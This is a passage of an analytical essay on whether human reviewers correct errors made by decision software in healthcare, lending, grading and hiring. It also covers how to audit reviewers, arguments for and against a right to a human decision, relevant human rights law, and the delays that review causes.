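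More time alone does not ensure that reviewers correct the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' reliance on AI, describes the evidence on time pressure as inconclusive and suggests that its effect may depend on the task. Reviewers need some minimum, since nobody can review a claim in Cigna's 1.2 seconds, but they may use time beyond that to look for reasons to agree with the machine.

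A better display can create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to check AI agents' work so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A survey of reviewers' confidence would therefore mislead an employer about their accuracy.

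One aid for legal reviewers did improve accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a program that helps people check whether a creditor has met the requirements for winning a debt case by default. Reviewers who used it were 6.0% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The program may have helped because it broke the decision into small questions that a person could check against the court papers, such as whether the request matched the complaint. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is much easier than solving the problem alone. Comparing two documents is presumably easier than judging whether a textbook passage supports a diagnosis.

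Loan officers could benefit from similar help. If the screen shows "missed payment in March, see entry 14" instead of only "payment behaviour: high risk", the officer can compare the entry with a letter from the applicant's old bank.

Another common design sends people only the cases in which the software has little confidence, as Texas does with some written exam answers. This saves time, but reviewers may also be weak on those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the model had little confidence, 76 of which it had got wrong. Among people who saw the model's suggestions, 77% adopted the suggestion when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The assistance significantly improved their accuracy only on the questions that the model had got right. Organisations that refer doubtful cases to people might do better to leave out the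 software's guess.

### Testing the reviewers

Airport X-ray systems insert images of weapons to test whether security staff notice them, and the staff know this. A bank could test its reviewers in the same way with invented applications, giving some a wrong recommendation and others a correct one, and making sure that no decision on them was ever sent out. Reviewers' responses to the wrong recommendations would measure *d*, and their responses to the correct ones would measure *f*.

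The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If an officer catches 15 of 50, the best estimate of *d* is 30%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 19% and 44%. Combining several officers' results would give a better estimate for the bank, though not for each officer. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because even inattentive officers would catch obvious errors such as negative incomes.

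Planted cases may also make reviewers more attentive, since an officer who expects a test this week has a reason to read the file. They could equally teach her to override whatever looks odd, which would raise *f*, so the bank should not reward her only for catching errors. The experiments on radiologists and dermatologists used wrong advice in a similar way to measure how people reviewed, but did not test whether repeated checks made them better at it.

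An audit of real decisions avoids the problem of inventing realistic cases. Auditors often look only at overrides, and that leaves out the errors that a reviewer missed. Our officer overrode 75 of 1,000 recommendations and accepted 925, of which 70 were wrong. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the score could re-examine all 75 overrides and a random 100 of the accepted cases. If her judgement is good, she will find that 30 of the overrides were justified, and that seven or eight of the 100 accepted recommendations were wrong, which implies roughly 70 in all. The bank can then estimate all three quantities:

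*e* = (30 + 70) / 1,000 = 10%

*d* = 30 / 100 = 30%

*f* = 45 / 900 = 5%

That means 175 second reviews for 1,000 decisions. A bank that makes many thousands of decisions could sample a much smaller share. Planners who lack such figures have to guess. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation for America's main food benefit programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the software flags. Reviewing just the flagged cases would bring 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate if reviewers corrected all the real errors flagged, and 17 if they corrected 60%.

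The second reviewer can be wrong too, particularly if she works for the same manager and has learned the same habits. A bank can test loan decisions more directly by lending to a small random group of applicants just below the cut-off and seeing who repays. It would lose money on some of them, but it would learn something about the people it normally refuses.

Reviewers should see the results of the decisions they review. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the software's, had turned out well. The centre's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and continuously monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI. The experiment tested neither proposal. Monitoring outcomes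 is the more urgent of the two in hiring, because a second reviewer might find every individual choice reasonable even when the employer interviews far more people from one group than from another.

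## Is there a right to a human decision?

A bank might owe a loan applicant a human review even if the reviewer corrects few of the software's mistakes. The campaign for meaningful human control over weapons was never only about accuracy, and many of its supporters would object even to a machine that never hit a civilian. If a similar objection holds for decisions about treatment, loans, grades and jobs, people have a claim to a human decision whether or not it is more accurate. If it doesn't, the case for human review depends on how well reviewers do, and will be weakest where the software makes the fewest mistakes.

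### What carries over from weapons

The two settings differ in ways that affect almost every argument:

| | Autonomous weapons | Care, credit, education and work |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the harm | Impossible after a death | Often possible, but not for missed rehabilitation or a job that someone else now has |
| Time to decide | Sometimes seconds, as in missile defence | Usually days, except in emergencies |
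| Number of decisions | One attack may cover several strikes | One cut-off may produce thousands of refusals |
| Appeal | None for the person killed | Possible for those who know about the decision and object |
| Power | Opponents who may both be armed | An institution that holds the money and the records |

Human control over a weapon has to come before the attack, because anyone it kills cannot appeal. A bank can reverse a refusal a week later, so review on request can provide much of the human control needed in lending. Decisions where waiting itself causes the harm are closer to the military case, because a later review may come too late. Gene Lokken needed rehabilitation while his leg was healing, and an employer that has filled a job is unlikely to dismiss the new employee to make room for an applicant it wrongly rejected.

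Speed gives armies a reason to leave people out of decisions. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, warns that operators can lack the time to check a target in fast operations, and that their control may become a formality when they believe the machine is more reliable than they are, according to Digi24's *Consiliul Europei cere „dezarmarea” inteligenței artificiale*. Reviews by insurers' doctors can also become a formality, but the doctors have less of an excuse, because outside emergencies nobody has to refuse a claim within seconds. The hurry comes mostly from the cost of paying reviewers.

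*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. A committee that approves a cut-off for granting credit knows just as little about the people the cut-off will affect, and it affects far more people. The demand that somebody understand a system before using it therefore applies fully to lending.

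Arguments about dignity in the debate over autonomous weapons apply less well to decisions on medical care, credit, education and employment. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war better than soldiers do. They still object to these weapons, because the law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but doesn't oblige them to. While fighting in Spain, George Orwell decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. A weapon that used force whenever the law allowed would have shot him. Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom to refrain is part of human dignity, both for the soldier who has it and for the enemy he could kill, whose fate is not yet settled.

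A loan officer has a similar freedom when she lends to someone the bank could lawfully refuse. The comparison fails in the other sectors. A patient whose policy covers her care shouldn't need anyone's mercy to get what the insurer owes her. An examiner who raises one pupil's grade out of pity puts her ahead of pupils who did equally well. Discretion can also make people worse off, because an officer may be lenient with those who remind him of himself and strict with everyone else.

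Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that soldiers can be cruel, and that a large enough reduction in suffering might outweigh their argument. They also consider decision support less objectionable than autonomous weapons, at least on grounds of dignity. So their argument might count against a bank with no loan officers, but it has little bearing on one whose officers follow a score too readily.

### What the human is for

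The philosopher Jovana Davidovic complains that people who call for meaningful human control seldom say what they want it for. She distinguishes five purposes, which lead to different institutions:

- If the purpose is safety and precision, an organisation should put people wherever tests show that they reduce errors. That may be far from the individual decision.
- If it is responsibility, somebody must be answerable for the outcome, but this could be the manager who bought the system. Accountability in the narrower sense of knowing why a decision went one way may need only a good explanation, which software can sometimes supply.
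- If it is morality and dignity, then on most accounts a human must take the final step.
- If it is democratic engagement and consent, the people whom the system affects must understand it well enough to agree, object or challenge a result.
- If it is the stability of an institution, the mere appearance of control may be enough to keep the public's trust.

A bank could serve one of these purposes well and another badly. Suppose it removes its loan officers, audits a random sample of decisions every month and corrects the model when it finds a pattern of errors. It may make fewer mistakes, but no human makes the final decision, and applicants have no more say than before. Token review serves only the last purpose, and it stops doing so once people find out that the review is token. Davidovic leaves open whether appearances are a good reason for human control, but they are surely a poor one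 if applicants rely on a reviewer who can't help them.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American law professors, similarly ask what role a law intends for the human in the loop. That person might be there to correct errors, justify the decision, slow the process down, take responsibility or, as a "warm body", simply keep a job in human hands. The intended role affects how we should judge the law. If Colorado's reviewers are there to correct errors, the state should measure how many they correct. If they are there to give people a hearing, it should ask those people whether anyone listened.

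### Dignity and the indignity of being judged

The argument from dignity runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is entitled to treatment as someone with a life and reasons of her own, and not only as a set of data.
2. She receives that treatment in a serious decision only if whoever makes the decision can recognise her as such a person.
3. Software cannot recognise anyone.
4. Therefore a human must make serious decisions about her.

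One problem is that a human who can recognise someone as a person may not do so. Cigna's physicians could treat patients as people, but not in the average of 1.2 seconds they spent on each case. A right to a human decision would have to require that someone actually consider the case, which is harder to guarantee than a human signature.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, objects in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people are not always more respectful than machines. A human decision may mean that a powerful stranger examines someone's failings and perhaps comes to dislike her. An applicant who would have to explain a bankruptcy or a miscarriage to a loan officer might well prefer to fill in a form. Huq also suspects that the wish to talk to a person is close to an aesthetic preference, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary.

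That last point is weaker than he suggests, because many forms of respect depend on custom, and ignoring a custom is still disrespectful while people share it. But the point about powerful strangers is a good reason not to impose a human decision-maker on everyone. Dignity seems to support letting applicants choose whether a person decides their case. California's opt-out works roughly this way.

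Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend human decisions on moral grounds, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also accept that humans often perform badly when they review a machine's output. On that view, adding a reviewer is the wrong remedy, and some decisions should not go to software at all.

Huq partly agrees, since he would keep machines away from decisions that call for ethical judgement. The remaining dispute is about how many decisions call for it. A bank can predict whether a woman will repay a loan, but whether it should hold against her the payments she missed while caring for a dying parent is at least partly a moral question. Most credit models include an answer to that question without anyone having considered it.

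### Being judged on one's own case

Another argument for a human decision is that people should be judged on their own merits and conduct, while software judges them by generalising from others. On this view, a serious decision needs a human who considers the person's case individually. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends human judgement on roughly these grounds, which he calls individual justice.

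Huq replies that people generalise too. A loan officer who distrusts short employment histories learned to do so from earlier borrowers. Generalising is also not always unfair. Governments make everyone wear a seat belt because of crash statistics, for example. A company can also give its software more facts about an individual than a busy officer would read.

He takes one version of the argument more seriously, with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. In it, a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner is out of the room and infers from those odds that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's depends on what the screen shows. If it had been red, she would have noticed, while the owner would still have believed it was blue.

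This matters when somebody has to establish what a person did. Suppose 90% of the drivers at an airport cheat, and a ride-hailing company closes the account of everyone who works there. The company will be right about nine drivers in ten, but the tenth will lose his account however honestly he drives, so the policy gives him no reason to be honest. Huq doubts that this gives individuals much of a complaint, because deterrence is the authorities' interest, not theirs. He seems to dismiss the complaint too quickly, since people have their own interest in being able to stay out of trouble by behaving well.

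Predictions differ from judgments about past events because nobody can have witnessed the outcome. When a bank asks whether an applicant will repay, statistics about similar borrowers may be the best evidence available both to a loan officer and to software. A driver accused of fraud therefore has a stronger claim to be judged on individual evidence than a loan applicant. Pupils in England in 2020 fell between the two, because the formula predicted an exam result but universities used the grade as a record of what the pupil had achieved.

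Even the driver is claiming a right to evidence about his own trip, which a human could gather but so could software, by checking his route against traffic reports. The case for a person is stronger when nobody thought to include the relevant fact. Solove and Matsumi object that automated decisions rely too much on quantifiable information, at the expense of everything else. A credit file may show two years without a salary but not the reason. Software that reads letters might take the reason into account too, so the objection applies to many current systems but not to every possible one.

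*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a version of this right that an institution could apply. Whether a rule respects someone's right to be an exception depends on how individualised the rule is, how uncertain its result is and how much harm a mistake would do. A bank with little information about an applicant would have to examine her application more closely before refusing her a mortgage than before refusing her instalments on a pair of shoes.

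Some decisions leave no room for exceptions. If a grant is open only to households with an income below £20,000, an applicant who earns £25,000 gains nothing by explaining her circumstances to a person. Huq makes this point about any law with a fixed list of relevant facts. A reviewer can only check whether the £25,000 figure is correct, though that may be all an applicant with a mistake in her file needs.

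### Who appeals, and what happens to the errors

The argument from contestability has more modest premises. Every procedure produces some mistakes, and the affected person is often the only one who can point them out. She can get a mistake corrected only if someone with authority will listen to reasons the software's designers did not anticipate. So anyone who receives a serious adverse decision should be able to reach such a person.

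Huq illustrates the argument with a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

But he thinks the story is misleading. People with bad cases will appeal too, and the reviewer will sometimes believe them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low grades. The grades are correct, but reviewers mistakenly raise some of them, so the appeals add errors.

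How likely this is depends on who appeals. Take 1,000 refusals, 80 of them wrong, and a reviewer who reverses 60% of the wrong refusals she sees and 5% of the correct ones. Let *a* be the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *b* the share of rightly refused people who do:

errors removed = 80 × 60% × *a* − 920 × 5% × *b* = 48*a* − 46*b*

- If 30% of the wrongly refused and 10% of the rightly refused appeal, there are about 10 fewer errors.
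- If 5% of the wrongly refused and 20% of the rightly refused appeal, there are about 7 more.

An institution can influence these numbers. A clear notice, written reasons and free help would encourage people with good cases to appeal when they would otherwise give up. Asking for evidence, such as the old bank's letter about the missed payment, would make it harder for a persuasive applicant with a bad case to succeed. The objection is therefore a reason to design appeals carefully, and it is strongest against appeals that reward confidence and spare time.

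Counting every error equally also favours the objection. The bank may lose some money if a reviewer wrongly reverses a refusal, but an applicant who is wrongly refused may lose her home. Still, Huq is right that every error harms somebody. An undeserved benefit may use up money that another family needed, and an undeserved grade may take another pupil's university place.

His best evidence comes from criminal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple paper-based algorithm, advisory for judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some courts, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. But those judges gained discretion over every sentence, whereas a reviewer who may depart from a result only because of a documented mistake has much less room to be inconsistent.

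### A better machine instead

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. It would include fair procedure, privacy and equality. He argues that the important question about Taylor is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it made an error in her case. Courts and regulators would test the system and have it improved. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes his aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

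In statistics, a score is calibrated if the risks it gives match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 10% of borrowers given a 10% risk of default should default. This test is useful but limited, because a program that gave every applicant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between safer and riskier applicants.

A more informative score can be calibrated and still treat two groups very differently. Suppose that a bank refuses everyone with a 50% risk and lends to everyone with a 10% risk:

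| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 10% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Applicants with a 50% risk, all refused | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 700 | 820 |
| Would repay but are refused | 250 | 100 |
| Share of good payers refused | 36% | 12% |

The score is equally well calibrated for both groups, yet the bank turns away good payers in group A three times as often as in the other group. When groups default at different rates, no realistic score can equalise every such measure at once. Huq recognises this, and points out that replacing the software with people wouldn't solve the problem. The right he proposes covers equality as well as statistical calibration, so a court would have to decide which inequality matters most. He wrote about decisions by the state, so applying the right to banks and employers would take a further argument or a statute.

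A right of this kind is also hard for one person to use. An applicant can show that she paid a debt, but she needs data on thousands of other people to show that a model is badly calibrated. The plaintiffs suing Workday have lawyers and an expert, but the company says even they lacked data on age.

Huq worries that correcting cases one at a time may delay repairs to the system, but it can also lead to them. People in Arkansas who had lost hours of care went to court, and the state learned through their cases that its care algorithm mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes. Appeals are a poor substitute for testing because few people bring them, but they can uncover faults that the testers never looked for. If an agency records why its reviewers reverse decisions, it can use those records to help improve the software.

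### Someone to answer for it, or someone to blame

The last argument in favour is about responsibility. When a decision seriously wrongs someone, she is entitled to an answer from a person she can fairly hold responsible. Nobody can hold software responsible in that sense, so a person must take responsibility for the decision.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. Because of automation, they had little practice doing so at that altitude. Public accounts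 concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

A loan officer with ninety seconds per file is in a similar position. Her signature lets the bank tell the applicant that a person decided, and blame her for a wrong refusal when a regulator asks. More training could make this worse if she still had no time, because the bank could then say she should have known better.

Elish's objection is compatible with the argument's premises but undermines the usual way of acting on them. Someone should answer for the refusal, and it should be whoever chose the software, the cut-off and the workload. Making the company liable may achieve this better than naming a reviewer. Company liability would not satisfy someone who thinks that dignity requires a human to make the final decision, which is one reason to distinguish between Davidovic's purposes.

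Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* proposes moving responsibility further up, to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the human oversight it plans. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Under such a rule, Arkansas would have had to explain in advance why nurses who knew their patients should lose the power to adjust hours of care.

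Institutional oversight would stop some bad systems before they hurt anyone, which no appeal can do. But Green writes about governments, and no elected body approves a bank's scoring model, so a regulator would have to take on the task. Like human review, oversight can also become a formality, as New York City's barely enforced law on hiring software showed. And even when a system is well justified, a person whose file contains somebody else's debt still needs someone to correct it.

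### What human rights law requires

According to Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, human rights specialists have responded to automated public decisions with some hope and more worry. Optimists expect cheaper legal help and more predictable decisions, while critics fear arbitrariness, inequality and new forms of social control. Existing rights partly address these fears, but none clearly amounts to a general right to a human decision.

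Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal in disputes over civil rights and criminal charges. It can help someone whose welfare benefits an agency has cut, but it generally allows the agency to decide first, by any method, as long as a court can examine the matter properly afterwards. It usually offers less to someone refused a loan, because she had no right to the loan. American law is no clearer, and Huq doubts that the constitutional guarantee of due process requires a human to check a machine's decision.

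Discrimination is prohibited whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, warns that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge". The experiments on hiring showed that a human reviewer may not notice discrimination, so the right not to be discriminated against is at least as strong a reason for testing and disclosure as for human review.

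Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to an effective remedy, comes closest to a right to a human decision. Anyone with an arguable claim that a state has violated their Convention rights must be able to take it to a national authority that can provide a remedy. This favours letting people contest decisions, but the person who hears the claim need not have taken part in the original decision.

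The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to give people enough information to contest decisions that AI makes or "substantially" informs. This protection would still apply if a person signed off on the decision. The convention also requires effective procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights. Its official explanatory report mentions human review as an example, but the convention doesn't give individuals a right to demand it.

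The convention is also not yet in force. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. It therefore needs four more, including at least three from member states, since the EU is not one. Portfolio suggests that governments are slow partly because ratification takes parliamentary work, and partly because the convention would set up a conference of the parties that could gradually define what the convention requires of them.

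States must apply the convention to public authorities but have more freedom over private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the same principles to both. The EU will do so mainly through the AI Act, according to its declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention may therefore add little for people refused something by a private company in the EU. For example, ratification doesn't add private insurers' decisions on claims to the Act's high-risk list.

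The European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that proposes adding a right to "algorithmic transparency" to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). The right would give people clearer information about how automated systems make or influence decisions. Like the convention, it would help people challenge a decision but would not guarantee that a human made it.

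### Who pays for the wait

Human review costs more than reviewers' salaries, because other people have to wait. Suppose that a reviewer can finish 10 cases a day and that cases arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from arrival to decision, in days, is:

average time = 1 / (cases she can finish per day − cases that arrive per day)

When a reviewer gets 9 new cases a day, people wait one day on average, but when she gets 9.8, they wait five. A rule that adds less than one case a day can therefore make everyone wait five times as long, including urgent patients. An insurer could hire a second reviewer, but a public hospital may not find one, or may have to take one from the wards.

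These delays matter morally in the same way errors do. A patient who waits four days for permission to move to a rehabilitation unit loses four days of rehabilitation, even if the move is approved. A borrower may have to pay a late fee while the bank considers her application. Both are easy to overlook because nobody refused them anything.

Letting software approve requests, but not refuse them, avoids much of the delay. If a doctor takes three days to review each of 1,000 requests, patients wait a total of 3,000 days. If software approves 800 immediately and the doctor reviews only the other 200, they wait 600. Medicare's WISeR pilot divides the work this way. The software will approve some care that patients don't need, but the insurer can check a sample for those mistakes afterwards, whereas a patient may never recover from a wrongful refusal.

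A preference for human judgement can also hurt people directly when the software is better. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and returned to human decisions, which found far fewer of them. Huq cites this as a sign of public anxiety about machines. The change presumably also made households with defective pipes wait longer for new ones. If a doctor often misses a disease that software would find, that doctor's patients have as good a reason to demand the software as other patients have to demand a doctor.

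These drawbacks, together with the arguments about appeals and blame, support something narrower than a general right to a human decision. If a refusal would do irreparable harm, a person with the time and authority to change it should review it before it takes effect. For most loans and many other decisions, it is enough that the applicant knows software was involved, can see the main reasons and can quickly reach someone able to correct the result. In both cases, the person affected is also entitled to a system that someone has tested and is accountable for.

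Legislators can decide whether an insurer must keep paying for care while a decision to stop is under review. If it may stop paying, the patient carries the risk and the insurer has little reason to hurry. Requiring it to pay until the reviewer has decided means that delay costs the insurer money, but some patients would then appeal hopeless cases to gain a few more days of care, at the expense of other members through their premiums.
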